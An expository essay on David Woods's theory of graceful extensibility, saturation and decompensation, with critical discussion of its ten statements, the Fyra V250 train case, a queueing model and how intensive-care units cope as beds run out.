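# Graceful extensibility, saturation and decompensation: how systems run out of capacity to adapt, and what this implies for AI failures

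## What the theory explains and the terms it uses

The theory of graceful extensibility explains how organizations and technical systems keep working, or fail to, when events exceed what they can normally handle. David Woods developed the theory. He is an engineer at Ohio State University who has worked for four decades on safety in fields such as aviation, nuclear power and critical care medicine. He holds that every system can adjust to only a limited range of conditions, that events will eventually fall outside that range, and that long-run survival depends on being able to extend the range when they do.

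The theory tries to explain why systems that cope well with expected trouble can collapse suddenly under trouble their designers never had in mind, often after years of improving results. *Resilience is a Verb* (Woods, 2018) mentions computer outages that left several airlines unable to manage their flights. If well-tuned systems are this fragile, they should fail far more often than they do. Woods's explanation is that people in certain roles notice when the standard plan no longer fits and rework it as they go. The post *dealing with new kinds of trouble* (2021), on the software blog Surfing Complexity, describes this from the operator's side. Nobody designed the system for the new failure, so the people running it have to improvise changes until it works again. Because good improvisation leaves little trace, managers who see only smooth operation may conclude that the design was sound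 all along, and then cut the slack that made the improvisation possible.

The theory matters for AI because even a long list of foreseen hazards does not show what happens when an unforeseen one arrives. In *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate*, Woods (2025) applies the theory to AI agents and argues that developers overestimate what their algorithms can do and underestimate how difficult real-world anomalies and exceptions are.

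### Four meanings of resilience

Woods helped found resilience engineering, the field from which the theory comes, in the early 2000s, after several accidents at NASA. He was an advising investigator for one of them, the loss of the space shuttle Columbia. Researchers in the field study both why systems fail and how people handle surprises well. Much of their evidence comes from emergency medicine, space mission control and the teams that keep large websites running. The chapter *The four cornerstones of resilience engineering* proposes a working definition of a resilient system as one that can adjust before, during or after a disturbance and so keep performing as required.

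Elsewhere, people use the word "resilience" much more loosely. *A resilience glossary shaped by context* (Mentges, Halekotte and colleagues, 2023) cites a review that compares 251 definitions. Woods (2015) sorted the technical uses into four groups, and a hospital emergency department can illustrate them all.

Rebound is the return to a previous state after a shock. An emergency department that treats the victims of a bus crash overnight and has its ordinary waiting times back by noon has rebounded. The term describes the outcome but doesn't explain what the department had in place beforehand that made recovery possible. Robustness is the ability to absorb a wider range of disturbances identified in advance. Managers know that the power sometimes fails and that influenza comes every winter, so they install a generator and open extra beds in December.

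Graceful extensibility is a system's ability to extend its capacity to adapt when surprising events challenge the limits of that capacity. For example, when a disaster brings a hospital more casualties than any plan allowed for, the emergency staff take over neighboring space, bring in personnel from other departments, get scans and laboratory tests faster, and change the order in which they treat people. Sustained adaptability is the ability to keep adapting over years as patients, technologies, budgets and diseases change. Woods links it to how a whole network of units is arranged. A hospital has it if its emergency department can still respond this way ten years later, after several rounds of new equipment and cost-cutting.

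### Why more robustness does not supply extensibility

To make a system robust against a threat, a designer has to understand the threat. Each protective measure lets the system handle more of one kind of disturbance, but doesn't determine what happens past the new limit. Woods gives an example from the early months of COVID-19 in an interview, Increment's *Dr. David D. Woods* (2021). Pre-pandemic guidelines, which were sound for known illnesses, suggested responding aggressively to low blood oxygen, and clinicians had to learn that this could be an over-response with the new disease. Physicians corrected their approach through an informal network that no hospital had built as a safeguard against this virus. It formed as they compared notes on treatment.

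Woods also makes the stronger claim that pursuing optimal performance can make a system worse at handling surprise. He relies on a 2000 physics paper by Jean Carlson and John Doyle, who found that systems tuned to withstand particular disturbances become fragile to unexpected ones and to flaws in their own design. Woods adds that as such systems grow larger and more interconnected, their average performance improves but the proportion of large collapses rises. Applying a physics result to hospitals and companies is an extrapolation, though Woods supports it with cases. It also doesn't follow that every protective measure reduces flexibility. Money spent on a generator might have paid for on-call nurses, but in a blackout the generator also frees the nurses already there to do other things.

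Mentges and colleagues report that some specialists think resilience management adds nothing to existing risk management. They think the two complement each other, since risk management deals with specific, foreseeable threats, while resilience management assumes that some risks can be neither predicted nor avoided. They also disagree with Woods, who treats resilience as the opposite of brittleness, because they think it has no true opposite. Some of this disagreement is over the word "resilience", which people were already using for so many different things that Woods introduced the narrower term "graceful extensibility".

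Graceful extensibility differs from graceful degradation, an older engineering idea that Woods places under robustness. Graceful degradation is an orderly loss of function under a threat that designers understood. During a power cut, an emergency department might keep its resuscitation rooms running on the generator and close the minor-injuries clinic, in a planned order. Graceful extensibility means finding additional ways to respond, with new resources, working relationships and priorities, when the plan does not cover what is happening. Both can occur on the same night. Staff may close the clinic according to plan and then turn its waiting room into a ward, which no plan mentioned.

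### The two assumptions

Woods bases the theory on the assumptions that resources are always finite and that change continues. Surfing Complexity's *There is no escape from the adaptive universe* (2020) says that both assumptions sound banal, but that engineers often ignore them when designing systems.

Because resources are finite, no system can prepare for everything, so the range of conditions it can handle has a limit. Because change continues, conditions will not stay inside that range, and the limit itself moves. Every system therefore eventually meets events at or beyond its limit, and a system that cannot stretch there will break. Woods adds that, for the same two reasons, no unit can have enough of this ability alone, which is why an emergency department needs help from the rest of the hospital in a disaster.

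The premises are hard to dispute, but they imply only that surprises will come, not how often or how large they will be, and they do not settle how much reserve is worth keeping. People also have trouble locating the limit of a system's capacity to adapt. *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness* (Woods, 2016) describes this limit as a transition zone that may be sharp or blurred, fixed or moving, and argues that the people responsible for a system generally believe it is less brittle than it is.

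### Terms for capacity and its limits

To illustrate the terms, suppose an emergency department has the staff and space to treat twenty patients at once, and fourteen are there now.

An *adaptive unit*, which Woods calls a "unit of adaptive behavior", is anything that can adjust its own behavior to meet demands. The department is one, and so are a nurse, the whole hospital and the controller that regulates a ventilator. *Adaptive capacity* is a unit's potential to change how it works when conditions change, and it exists before trouble comes. Nurses trained in several roles give the department adaptive capacity even on a day when nobody needs to switch roles.

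*Capacity for maneuver* is the part of a unit's range of responses that is still available for new demands. Here it is room for six more patients. *Saturation* is the state in which present demands have used up that capacity, which happens in this department at twenty patients. The *risk of saturation* is how close a unit is to running out, judged by comparing its remaining capacity with present and coming demands. Six free places are enough on a quiet afternoon but too few when ambulances are bringing ten people from a highway crash, even though the department looks the same from inside.

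The twenty places, together with ordinary adjustments such as moving a nurse between rooms, make up the department's *base adaptive capacity*, which is what it can handle when working normally. If the staff can handle thirty patients by opening a corridor and calling in off-duty surgeons, the extra ten places are *extended adaptive capacity*, which a unit adds near or beyond its usual limit. *Brittleness* is a sudden collapse of performance when events push a system to or past its limits. In a brittle department, when the twenty-first patient arrives, staff lose track of who is sickest and care gets worse for everyone.

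Woods also offers a second definition of brittleness that is meant to be easier to measure, as too little graceful extensibility to manage the risk of saturation. He defines graceful extensibility as the opposite of brittleness, so each term is defined using the other. Capacity for maneuver keeps the definitions from being circular, because an observer can at least try to measure it separately.

In this theory, *surprise* means an event that falls near or outside the limits of what a unit's model of the world prepared it for, however frequent the event is. *Graceful extensibility in asset management* (Moerman, Schraagen and colleagues, 2021) quotes Woods's description of base adaptive capacity as "a partial model of fitness". A department's normal staffing and routines, for example, amount to a guess about the demands it will face, and a surprise occurs when that guess is wrong.

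Woods distinguishes this from misjudging how often events happen. When Hurricane Harvey flooded Houston, it was the city's third year in a row with a flood rated as a one-in-500-year event. Better statistics might correct an estimate like that. They would have helped clinicians less early in the pandemic, when clinicians could see patients with low oxygen on every shift and still be following guidance that did not fit the disease.

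Finally, *tempo* is how fast events develop compared with how fast people or machines can notice and respond to them. In spring 2020, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention sent hospitals revised guidance several times a day, and according to Woods, the hospitals' problem became keeping up with the revisions.

### Three patterns of breakdown

Woods and his colleague Matthieu Branlat distinguished three basic ways in which adaptive systems fail, using urban firefighting as their illustration.

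*Decompensation* is the collapse that follows when a system can no longer sustain a response that had been masking a growing disturbance. An emergency department might keep waiting times steady for days because staff skip breaks and stay late, then lose control within an hour once there are no more staff to call in.

*Working at cross-purposes* means that units act sensibly for their own goals but harm one another or the whole system. For example, a hospital ward that delays admissions to protect its own nurses leaves patients occupying emergency beds. *Colliding Dilemmas*, by Stephens, Woods and colleagues, examines how such locally sensible strategies interact in a hospital.

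*Getting stuck in outdated behavior* means relying on methods that worked in the past as evidence builds up that conditions have changed. Woods's example is the Columbia accident. Before it, people at NASA were under pressure to keep to their program and discounted signs that the shuttle was operating well outside its limits.

Woods pairs each pattern with a skill that offsets it. Anticipation counters decompensation, synchronizing work across roles and levels counters working at cross-purposes, and learning before a collapse counters outdated behavior. The patterns can also worsen one another. If a ward holds back its beds, for example, the emergency staff next door exhaust themselves sooner.

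### How the idea developed

The theory took about twelve years to reach its full form. In 2006 Woods was already describing resilience as the opposite of brittleness. That year he and the physician Richard Cook also set out the decompensation pattern and argued that incidents are valuable evidence because they show where a system's limits are and how it behaves near them. Woods and Branlat added the three-part classification in 2011.

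Woods (2015) then distinguished graceful extensibility from the other meanings of resilience. The name is a play on extensibility in software engineering, which Moerman and colleagues explain as designing software so that others can add functions later without a major revision of the architecture. The theory's other main source is control engineering, whose practitioners had long treated avoiding saturation as a basic goal. Woods extended this concern from machines to people and organizations. In 2018 he published the full theory as ten statements about managing the risk of saturation, networks of adaptive units, and overcoming the constraints on what any one unit can see and do. He called them "proto-theorems" and said they needed further empirical testing.

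## The ten statements of the theory and how they have been tested

Woods wrote the ten statements to explain why some systems keep adapting as their surroundings change, while others adapt well at first and then collapse when some feature of their environment changes. According to Surfing Complexity's *Plus c'est la même chose, plus ça change* (2021), he set six requirements for any theory that explains this difference. One is that the theory must give units of any size a way to adjust how they adapt, so a list of reasons why systems fail would not be enough.

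Statements S1 to S3 concern a single unit and its risk of saturation. S4 to S6 concern networks of units that depend on one another, and S7 to S10 concern constraints on every unit, including limits on what it can see and how well it knows itself. The table explains each statement in plain words, with examples from an imaginary railway company.

| | Statement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| S1 | Every unit can adapt only so far. | With eight spare trains, the company can replace eight broken ones. |
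| S2 | Events will go past that limit. | On an icy morning, eleven trains break down. |
| S3 | To survive such events, a unit needs some way to stretch its capacity. | Managers hire buses and call in off-duty drivers. |
| S4 | No unit can stretch far enough alone. | The track switches have frozen too, and only the track owner can repair them. |
| S5 | Neighboring units can add to a unit's capacity or reduce it. | The track owner can open a second route, or close it for maintenance. |
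| S6 | Units put pressure on one another as they pursue their goals, and each adjusts its own compromises in response. | After the government starts fining late trains, dispatchers skip small stations to save time. |
| S7 | Units perform differently near their limits than far from them, so they need both base and extended capacity, and each comes at some cost to the other. | Spare trains look wasteful in July, but in January they keep the service running. |
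| S8 | Every unit has a particular position, and no position is best for seeing everything. | The control room can track every train but cannot hear a rattle under the floor. |
| S9 | Each viewpoint shows some things and hides others, and comparing viewpoints helps. | A driver and a mechanic together trace a fault that neither could explain alone. |
| S10 | Units misjudge their own capacity and that of others, and need to keep checking. | Managers count on eight spare trains, but three are waiting for parts. |

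Woods presents all ten statements as consequences of his two assumptions, that resources are finite and that change continues. Some do follow, but others need further premises about how real units behave.

### Single units: S1 to S3

S1 follows almost directly from scarcity. Responding to anything takes staff, time, energy or equipment, so a unit with limited amounts of these has a limited range of responses. As part of S1, Woods also claims that the location of the limit is uncertain, which scarcity alone does not establish. The uncertainty comes from change. A company can know exactly how many spare trains it owns, but trains age and the weather alters how many spares it will need.

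The derivation of S2 has a gap, because change can continue forever within a fixed range. The temperature in a greenhouse rises and falls every day, but a heater built for the coldest night will always be powerful enough if the nights never get colder. The derivation also needs the assumption that change does not stay within the range the unit can handle.

Stated precisely, the added premise is that in any year, whatever happened in earlier years, the chance of an event beyond the unit's limits is at least *p*. The chance of going *n* years without such an event is then at most (1 − *p*)^*n*, which shrinks toward zero as *n* grows. If the yearly chance is exactly 2 percent, the chance of at least one such event is about 64 percent over 50 years and 95 percent over 150.

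This argument depends on *p* staying above some fixed level. If a unit learned so fast that its yearly chance of meeting such an event started at 2 percent and halved every year, the chance of it ever meeting one would be less than 4 percent. Woods's second assumption implies that such learning is hard to sustain, because new technology, customers and competitors keep creating conditions that earlier lessons did not cover. That seems right for railways and hospitals, but it is less convincing for a unit with a short life or sheltered surroundings, which may go out of service before any surprise occurs.

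S3 follows from S1 and S2 only if the unit has to survive. A fuse protects the rest of the circuit by burning out at its limit, so it doesn't need to stretch beyond it. A server that engineers can replace in seconds may not need to stretch either. S3 applies to units whose failure would do significant harm. For other units, the question is whether the larger system can withstand losing them.

### Networks of units: S4 to S6

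S4, the statement that no unit can manage alone, does not follow from finite resources. If every unit has limits, so does every group of units, and events will eventually exceed the group's limits too. Neighbors can help only if they have something to spare when the first unit runs short and can deliver it in time. If a heat wave buckles rails across a country, each rail company's neighbors need help too. A company with large reserves and mild weather might go decades without needing help. S4 is therefore best read as an empirical generalization that the reserves a unit can maintain are usually too small for the surprises it meets, and that neighboring units usually do not all run short at once.

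S5 is easy to accept once units depend on one another. In practice, a neighbor can either add to a struggling unit's capacity or reduce it, and the difference matters. Woods draws on the political economist Elinor Ostrom's work on reciprocity, in which one unit gives up some of its limited resources to help another and trusts that the other will do the same when their positions are reversed. Helping takes time and attention from the helper's own work. He argues that when managers judge each unit only on its own targets, units stop helping, and the whole network becomes more brittle.

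S6 assumes that each unit has several conflicting goals and rebalances them when others put pressure on it. This describes people and organizations well but fits a thermostat badly, although Woods counts even a simple controller as an adaptive unit and means his statements to hold at every scale. A unit that finds a better compromise for itself may also make things worse for its neighbors, as a hospital ward does when it delays admissions.

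### The cost of optimizing: S7

Moerman and colleagues reproduce Woods's reasoning for S7 in their appendix. A unit improves its base capacity by achieving the same performance with fewer resources, and its extended capacity by getting more performance from the resources it has when it is close to saturation. Investing in either uses resources that could have gone to the other.

Finite resources explain part of this, since money spent on one purpose can't be spent on the other. But some investments serve both. A driver who knows every route is useful on ordinary days and even more useful when half the network is closed.

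Scarcity also does not explain why efficient systems should collapse. Suppose two companies each own 100 trains, and one company's timetable needs 90 while the other's needs 97. If eight trains break down, each company has 92 left. The cautious company runs its full timetable of 90. The efficient one is five trains short, but it still runs 92. It does worse only if the five missing trains disrupt others, for example by leaving drivers stranded in the wrong cities. S7 therefore also depends on the premise that disruption spreads more easily near saturation, so that performance drops suddenly there.

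Woods supports S7 with Carlson and Doyle's result that optimized systems are "robust yet fragile". Their theory, called highly optimized tolerance, concerns systems designed, or shaped by natural selection, to perform well under particular uncertainties. For example, a forest's owner could cut many firebreaks where lightning is common and few where it is rare. This protects the most timber for the money as long as lightning strikes in its usual places. But it also makes unusual losses much bigger, because a fire that a camper starts in one of the large unbroken stands may burn most of the forest.

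The review *Power laws and Self-Organized Criticality in Theory and Nature* (2013) gives a biological example. An organism may tolerate wide swings in its environment but die when a microscopic pathogen damages the mechanism that regulates its body. According to the review, Carlson and Doyle used simple models to argue that optimization might make systems robust yet fragile, and might produce a pattern of losses in which very large ones are unusually common. Woods states their conclusion more strongly and treats the trade-off as a fundamental characteristic of systems. Simple models cannot support that claim on their own.

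Pasqualetti, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Fragility Limits Performance in Complex Networks*, found a similar trade-off using mathematical analysis and numerical studies. They considered networks with linear dynamics, in which each part responds in proportion to the signals it receives. A large network of this kind cannot be both as robust as possible to changes in the strength of its connections and as efficient as possible at tasks such as responding to outside signals and sending information over long distances. This strengthens the case that performance and robustness can conflict for structural reasons. However, the result concerns changes in a network's connections, whereas Woods is concerned with events that nobody modeled. It also leaves out the most important part of his theory, how people reorganize their work during a crisis.

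Together, these results make S7 plausible as a tendency, but they do not show how steep the trade-off is in any real organization or whether a given efficiency measure will make that organization brittle.

### Position, perspective and self-knowledge: S8 to S10

A unit with limited attention and few sensors sees the world from some position and misses part of it. This part of S8 and S9 nearly follows from finite resources. Whether any position is best depends on what an observer wants to know. For routing trains, the control room may well have the best view. S9 also claims that people can overcome their limited views by comparing them. That claim is empirical, and it can fail. For example, a driver and a mechanic who rely on the same faulty sensor gain little by talking to each other.

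S10's weaker claim, that a limited unit in a changing world will have an imperfect picture of its own capacity, follows from the two assumptions. But these errors can be small and can go in either direction. Woods's stronger claim is that units tend to overestimate their base capacity and underestimate the demands on them, and therefore respond too slowly. Only evidence about actual units can establish such a bias, and that evidence is easy to misread. Accident reports would show a lot of overconfidence even if most units judged themselves accurately, because overconfident units get into trouble and attract investigators, while units that underrate themselves mostly don't.

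### The test on the Fyra V250

Moerman and colleagues describe their work as a first attempt to evaluate the theory empirically. They studied the V250, a high-speed train known as the Fyra, which the Dutch and Belgian railways bought for a line between Amsterdam and Brussels.

The project took more than eleven years. In 1996 the Dutch government privatized the national railway operator, NS, but remained its only shareholder. The government also required a new and unproven European safety system on the line. Only one manufacturer stayed in the bidding, and the railways gave it a turnkey contract, under which the manufacturer designs and builds the trains and delivers them ready for use at an agreed price and date. The railways had little experience with high-speed trains and wanted to pass on the risk, but the contract left them few chances to follow the design and testing and discover problems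 early.

The trains arrived five years late. The Dutch authority that approved them did not inspect any of them itself and relied on the findings of another body, which had not inspected them all. Service began in winter, on December 9, 2012, despite technical failures during trials. The railways withdrew the older service on the route at the same time. The operators took the whole fleet out of service on January 17, 2013, less than six weeks later, after ice had caused one train to lose a base plate and other trains had kept failing.

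The researchers used pattern matching, which compares what a theory predicts with a separate account of what happened. They collected videos, internal memos and reports, including material from a parliamentary inquiry, and coded 430 items, of which 176 were relevant to their proposition that complex train introductions can benefit from graceful extensibility. They then divided Woods's ten statements into 24 smaller ones and looked for each in the evidence.

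They found 21 of the 24. Some matches are specific. Faults that crossed the border involved trains and track in two countries, and no single organization could fix them, as one would expect from S4. In line with S5, the main contractor did not share everything it knew about defects, which left the other organizations less able to respond. People were too optimistic at every stage from the business case onward, as S10 predicts.

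Two of the three mismatches concern capacity for maneuver. The people involved did not recognize it as something to track, which Moerman and colleagues found understandable because it "currently lacks measurability". Nor did anyone treat risk as a changing relation between remaining capacity and future demands. The third mismatch is on S7, where the case provided no evidence for a distinction between base and extended capacity. These mismatches matter because they involve the theory's central quantity and the trade-off that gives the theory much of its practical interest.

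They are also hard to interpret, because "observed" means different things in different rows of the comparison. The researchers assessed capacity for maneuver by recording whether people in the project used the concept. People can run out of room to respond without having a name for it, so a negative finding on this point is weak evidence against Woods. Some of the positive findings are equally weak. One smaller statement under S2 holds that events near a unit's limits raise its risk of saturation regardless of how well it performs on ordinary days. The evidence listed for it is that the Dutch rail network is dense and will become busier. This may be true, but it does not test whether performance near the limit is independent of ordinary performance.

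The amount of evidence also varies between statements. S1 and S8 each have only about 2 percent of the 176 items, which is three or four items, while S6, about pressure between units, has 18 percent. The researchers say that no conclusions can be drawn from these shares.

One person did all the coding. Staff at the case organization reviewed it, but no second researcher repeated it independently, and Moerman and colleagues acknowledge a possible confirmation bias. They did not compare the evidence with any theory other than Woods's. Over-optimism, a poorly designed contract and conflicting political goals would explain much of the same history without reference to saturation.

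A bigger problem is that Moerman and colleagues selected the V250 as an example of failed adaptation and did not compare it with a successful introduction. If successful projects also had conflicting goals, optimistic managers and partners who withheld information, these features could not explain why the Fyra failed. A failed project also cannot show that graceful extensibility would have helped. The study shows that the theory is useful for organizing a complicated failure, but it does not confirm the theory.

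Woods cites Finkel's *On Flexibility* (2011), which compares matched cases of resilience and brittleness from military history, and studies of hospitals in which staff either extended their capacity or exhausted it. But he drew on this work when he wrote the ten statements, so it is not an independent test of them. Researchers would get stronger evidence by choosing several similar projects in advance and measuring each one's remaining capacity before learning which ones failed.

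### Is the theory circular?

Critics could object that the theory explains nothing, because Woods defines brittleness and graceful extensibility in terms of each other. An analyst can conclude that a company lacked graceful extensibility if it collapsed and had enough if it survived. If survival or collapse is the only evidence of how much graceful extensibility the company had, no outcome could count against the theory.

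Part of the reply is that Woods also describes brittleness simply as a sudden collapse of performance, and observers can measure how steeply performance falls as load increases. The other part is that if observers can measure a unit's capacity for maneuver, meaning how much room it has left, before a surprise, the theory makes a testable prediction: among similar units facing similar events, those with less room relative to demand should collapse sooner and more often.

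This answers the objection in principle, but in practice the answer depends on measuring capacity for maneuver, which the Fyra study found to be the part nobody could yet measure. Measuring it is easier for machines. A valve that is 70 percent open has 30 percent of its travel left. For organizations, researchers have proposed several ways of estimating the remaining capacity, but these tend to count only what people already know about. Graceful extensibility also includes the capacity people add when something unexpected happens, and nobody can list that completely beforehand. Unannounced exercises could reveal some of it. Until researchers make such measurements routinely, explanations that attribute past failures to low graceful extensibility deserve some suspicion.

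The ten statements also differ in how easily they could be refuted. S1 is close to a truism, and no period without surprises, however long, can refute S2, because a surprise may still come. This is acceptable for a theory's starting points, provided that the statements built on them are easier to refute.

Researchers could test S7 by ranking forty railway companies by how tightly they had scheduled their trains and staff, then waiting for a winter worse than any the companies had planned for. If the most tightly scheduled companies coped as well as the rest, and the result held in other industries, S7 would be in doubt. To test S10, the researchers could ask managers to estimate how many breakdowns their companies could absorb and compare the answers with what happened. If the estimates were too low as often as too high in companies that made no special effort to check them, that would count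 against Woods's claim about overconfidence.

Woods's disagreement with many managers about how to respond to a failure could also be tested. According to Woods, organizations tend to blame surprising failures on staff who departed from the rules, and respond by enforcing the rules more strictly. He argues that strict enforcement discourages the initiative people need when a plan stops fitting the situation. If he is right, sites that tighten enforcement should become worse at handling events the rules don't cover, even if they make fewer routine errors. If they became better at handling those events, that would support the managers' view over his.

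### What S2 implies for claims that every hazard has been found

S2 bears on any claim that engineers have found every hazard in a system. Such a claim can be true of a model. If a plant is modeled as twelve valves, each either open or closed, a team can check all 4,096 combinations. That check does not cover a valve that jams halfway, or a new owner who pumps a different liquid through the pipes. If S2 is correct, conditions outside the model will occur if the plant stays in use long enough.

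More analysis cannot remove this problem, because S10 includes the claim that units learn where their limits are only by being surprised or coming close to saturation. Neither a long list of hazards nor a long record without accidents can therefore show that every hazard has been found. Slides published by the US aviation regulator, the FAA (2022), adapt the old military saying about plans and enemies to "No plan survives first contact with a disaster-in-the-making". The slides make the same point about supposedly perfect software when it first handles real users' traffic.

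S2 alone cannot show that a particular system is unsafe or should stay out of use, because it does not predict when the next surprise will happen or how much damage it will cause.

Hazard analysis is still useful if S2 is true. In the earlier calculation, a 2 percent yearly chance of trouble became a 64 percent chance over 50 years. If analysis and better design cut the yearly chance to half a percent, the 50-year figure would fall to about 22 percent. Dealing with some hazards in advance also leaves people more capacity to respond to the rest. Many damaging events are of familiar kinds. Winter weather was a known risk for the Fyra, and new trains are known to have early faults, yet the operators had no adequate fallback when the trains failed.

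Woods holds that surprises follow recurring patterns, so hazard analysis can help even with events that nobody has listed. People can prepare for a kind of difficulty without knowing its exact form. Woods gives the example of space shuttle mission control, whose staff planned and practiced for many anomalies while expecting the next one to match none of them.

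## Saturation: how a unit runs out of room to respond and overloads others

A busy unit gets into trouble well before it is completely full. A simple model from queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, shows why. Suppose one clerk handles cases in the order they arrive. Cases arrive at random, on average λ an hour, and the clerk can clear μ an hour on average. The time a case takes also varies at random, and a case already under way needs, on average, as much more time as a new one. The clerk could also be a nurse, a computer server or a person who reviews actions that an AI system has flagged.

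Let *N* be the average number of cases in the office and *T* the average time a case spends there, from arrival to completion. A new case has to wait for the *N* cases ahead of it and then for its own turn, and each takes 1/μ hours on average, so *T* = (*N* + 1)/μ. *N* also equals λ*T*, because if two cases arrive every hour and each stays three hours, six will be there at a typical moment. Replacing *N* with λ*T* and solving for *T* gives

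*T* = 1/(μ − λ).

The table applies this to a clerk who clears ten cases an hour. Its last column gives the average time the clerk needs to catch up after 60 extra cases arrive at once.

| Arrivals an hour | Share of time the clerk is busy | Average number of cases present | Average time in the office | Time to clear a burst of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 1 | 12 minutes | 12 hours |
| 8 | 80% | 4 | 30 minutes | 30 hours |
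| 9 | 90% | 9 | 60 minutes | 60 hours |
| 9.5 | 95% | 19 | 120 minutes | 120 hours |

Going from 5 arrivals an hour to 8 adds 18 minutes to the average case, while going from 9 to 9.5 adds an hour. At 10 or more arrivals an hour, the formula no longer applies because the backlog never settles.

The steep rise comes from randomness in when cases arrive and how long they take. At 9.5 arrivals an hour the clerk has some spare time, but they cannot use an idle quarter of an hour in the morning to handle six cases that come in together after lunch. If cases arrived at even intervals and each took exactly six minutes, nobody would wait. If each case took six minutes but arrivals stayed random, the average time at 9.5 arrivals an hour would be about 63 minutes instead of 120. More predictable work shortens the average time, but that time still climbs steeply near full load.

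The burst is closer to what concerns Woods, because it falls outside the ordinary pattern. The clerk can work on the backlog only in the time left over from ordinary arrivals. With 5 arrivals an hour, the clerk can handle 5 extra cases an hour and clear the backlog in about 12 hours. With 8 arrivals an hour, the clerk can handle only 2 extra cases an hour and needs about 30 hours. Delayed cases wait about three hours longer on average in either office, but the delay affects around 120 cases in the first office and 300 in the second. If another burst of 60 arrives a day after the first, the quieter office has already caught up, while the busier one still has about 12 of the earlier cases to clear.

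The queue illustrates Woods's idea but is not his own model. Woods is concerned with a unit's whole range of responses, whereas this clerk only works at one speed, in one order, and without asking for help. When work piles up, real people change their speed, reorder their tasks and ask for help, which delays the trouble. But the queue understates how bad overload can get, because the clerk keeps clearing ten cases an hour however long the line becomes. In hospitals and computer systems, overload often slows the work or creates more of it, and then a unit can collapse instead of just falling behind.

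### What intensive-care staff do as beds run out

Richard Cook studied how people in an intensive-care unit manage when nearly every bed is full. Woods cites his chapter, *Being bumpable* (2006), as an example of how people adapt to control the risk of saturation. "Bumpable" is the staff's word for a patient who could move to a less intensive ward if someone sicker needed the bed. According to Stephens and colleagues, intensive-care units work out in advance which patients are bumpable, and this is one of the most important duties of a staff member called the "bedmeister".

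The list of bumpable patients is a form of capacity for maneuver that does not show up in a count of empty beds. Suppose two units each have twelve beds, all full, but one unit has three bumpable patients and the other has none. The first can accept three emergencies and the second cannot accept any, though an occupancy report would show the two as identical.

Using this capacity carries a risk, because a patient who leaves early may get worse on the ward and have to return after someone else has taken the bed. Woods and Erik Hollnagel, another founder of resilience engineering, analyzed the same study and list these "bouncebacks", along with bed crunches, among the things intensive-care units adapt to. They connect the study to Ashby's law of requisite variety, a principle from cybernetics that a controller's responses must be at least as varied as the disturbances it has to counter. Each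 time a bed fills, the unit has fewer ways to respond to the same variety of patients who might arrive.

Woods and Hollnagel add that even the staff may overlook this work. People repeat an adjustment until it becomes an ordinary part of the job, and then find it hard to describe. A manager who asks how the unit copes may get an honest answer that leaves out most of what people do. Woods and Hollnagel suggest studying situations where resources are nearly running out, because the adjustments are easier to see there.

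Skilled staff can be scarcer than beds. In *Strategies for adapting under pressure*, an interview study, intensive-care staff said the main source of pressure was a shortage of colleagues with the right skills and experience. They made most of their adjustments on the day, usually by moving staff around and deciding which patients and tasks came first, because demand was too unpredictable for them to do much beforehand.

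### When a whole hospital goes solid

An intensive-care unit can move a patient out only if another ward has a bed. *Going solid* (Cook and Rasmussen, 2005) describes what happens when every ward is full at once. The title comes from nuclear power workers' slang. A boiler normally contains both water and steam, and the steam acts as a cushion because it compresses easily. When the boiler fills completely with water, it "goes solid". Without the steam cushion, its behavior suddenly becomes dangerous and hard to control.

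The main example comes from a large American hospital. Surgeons were finishing a routine operation on patient A, who needed a place in the recovery room. The recovery room was full, partly because patient B was there waiting for an intensive-care bed. Patient C was in that bed and could have moved to an ordinary ward, but patient D had the ward bed. D was ready to go home but was waiting for a relative to collect him, and this delay was holding up the operating room.

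In a hospital with a few empty beds in each unit, the delay would have affected only D's bed. Cook and Rasmussen write that most hospitals used to be loosely coupled, meaning that events in one part had only a limited effect on the others. Without spare beds, each transfer has to wait for the one before it. If four transfers in a chain each independently have a 95 percent chance of happening on time, the chance that all four do is about 81 percent. The hospital as a whole can therefore become much less reliable even if each unit performs as well as before.

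The hospital stayed solid for about five weeks. Nurses and administrators matched each operation with a patient they expected to discharge, so that the bed would come free as the surgery ended. Senior managers joined in moment-to-moment decisions about individual beds, and the hospital created a new nursing post to coordinate them. These measures kept patients moving, but they made every operation depend on a forecast of when another patient would leave.

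Cook and Rasmussen describe another case in which such a forecast failed. Staff anesthetized a patient before an intensive-care bed was free, as had become routine, because they expected another patient to leave the unit. The other patient's condition then got worse, so no bed would be available after the operation, and the team canceled it.

Going solid also creates work, which is where a hospital differs most from the clerk's office. The least sick patients leave each unit first, so those who remain need more care and nurses have more to do for the same number of patients. Staff also spend time answering managers' questions about what is happening everywhere. Cook and Rasmussen also report how staff protect themselves. A unit may exaggerate how sick its patients are to get more nurses, or claim that an empty bed is still being cleaned. A doctor may keep a recovered patient in intensive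 care until the day of another patient's planned surgery, so that nobody else can take the bed in between. These tactics help the people who use them, but together they keep the hospital solid.

Cook and Rasmussen point out that running this full can be profitable because it spreads a hospital's fixed costs over more patients. They use Rasmussen's model, in which an organization moves within three boundaries: bankruptcy, overworked staff and accidents. Pressures from money and workload push it away from the first two and so toward the third. Going solid makes each movement larger, so a small disturbance that was once harmless can push the hospital past the accident boundary. Long periods without an accident make this more likely, because people gradually accept working closer to the limit.

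The model describes how accidents might become more likely, and Cook and Rasmussen support it with cases from clinicians. They did not count accidents in solid and ordinary hospitals, and they noted that little research on the question existed at the time. Medical researchers have since linked strain on intensive care to higher mortality. *The impact of intensive care strain on patients' outcomes* (2025), a study of units in several countries during the COVID-19 pandemic, cites these findings and adds that most measures of strain are simple ones, such as bed occupancy. This link fits Cook and Rasmussen's account but does not establish it, because a surge may also bring in sicker patients, who would be more likely to die in any hospital.

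### How one unit's defense uses up another's capacity

Hiding a bed is one way a hospital unit can protect its room to respond. Stephens and colleagues studied such strategies by looking at "boarding", which means keeping admitted patients in the emergency department after their treatment there has finished. They sorted the strategies into defensive, autonomous and cooperative ones. A defensive strategy restricts another unit or uses some of its capacity.

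At one hospital, the intensive-care unit delayed or refused patients from the emergency department until emergency staff had completed tasks such as laboratory tests or intensive treatments. Stephens and colleagues think a rule requiring one nurse for every intensive-care patient may have prompted this. The emergency department often remained responsible for waiting patients, even though the intensive-care unit had gained authority over their care. Stephens and colleagues cite research in which critically ill patients did worse when they were transferred to intensive care late.

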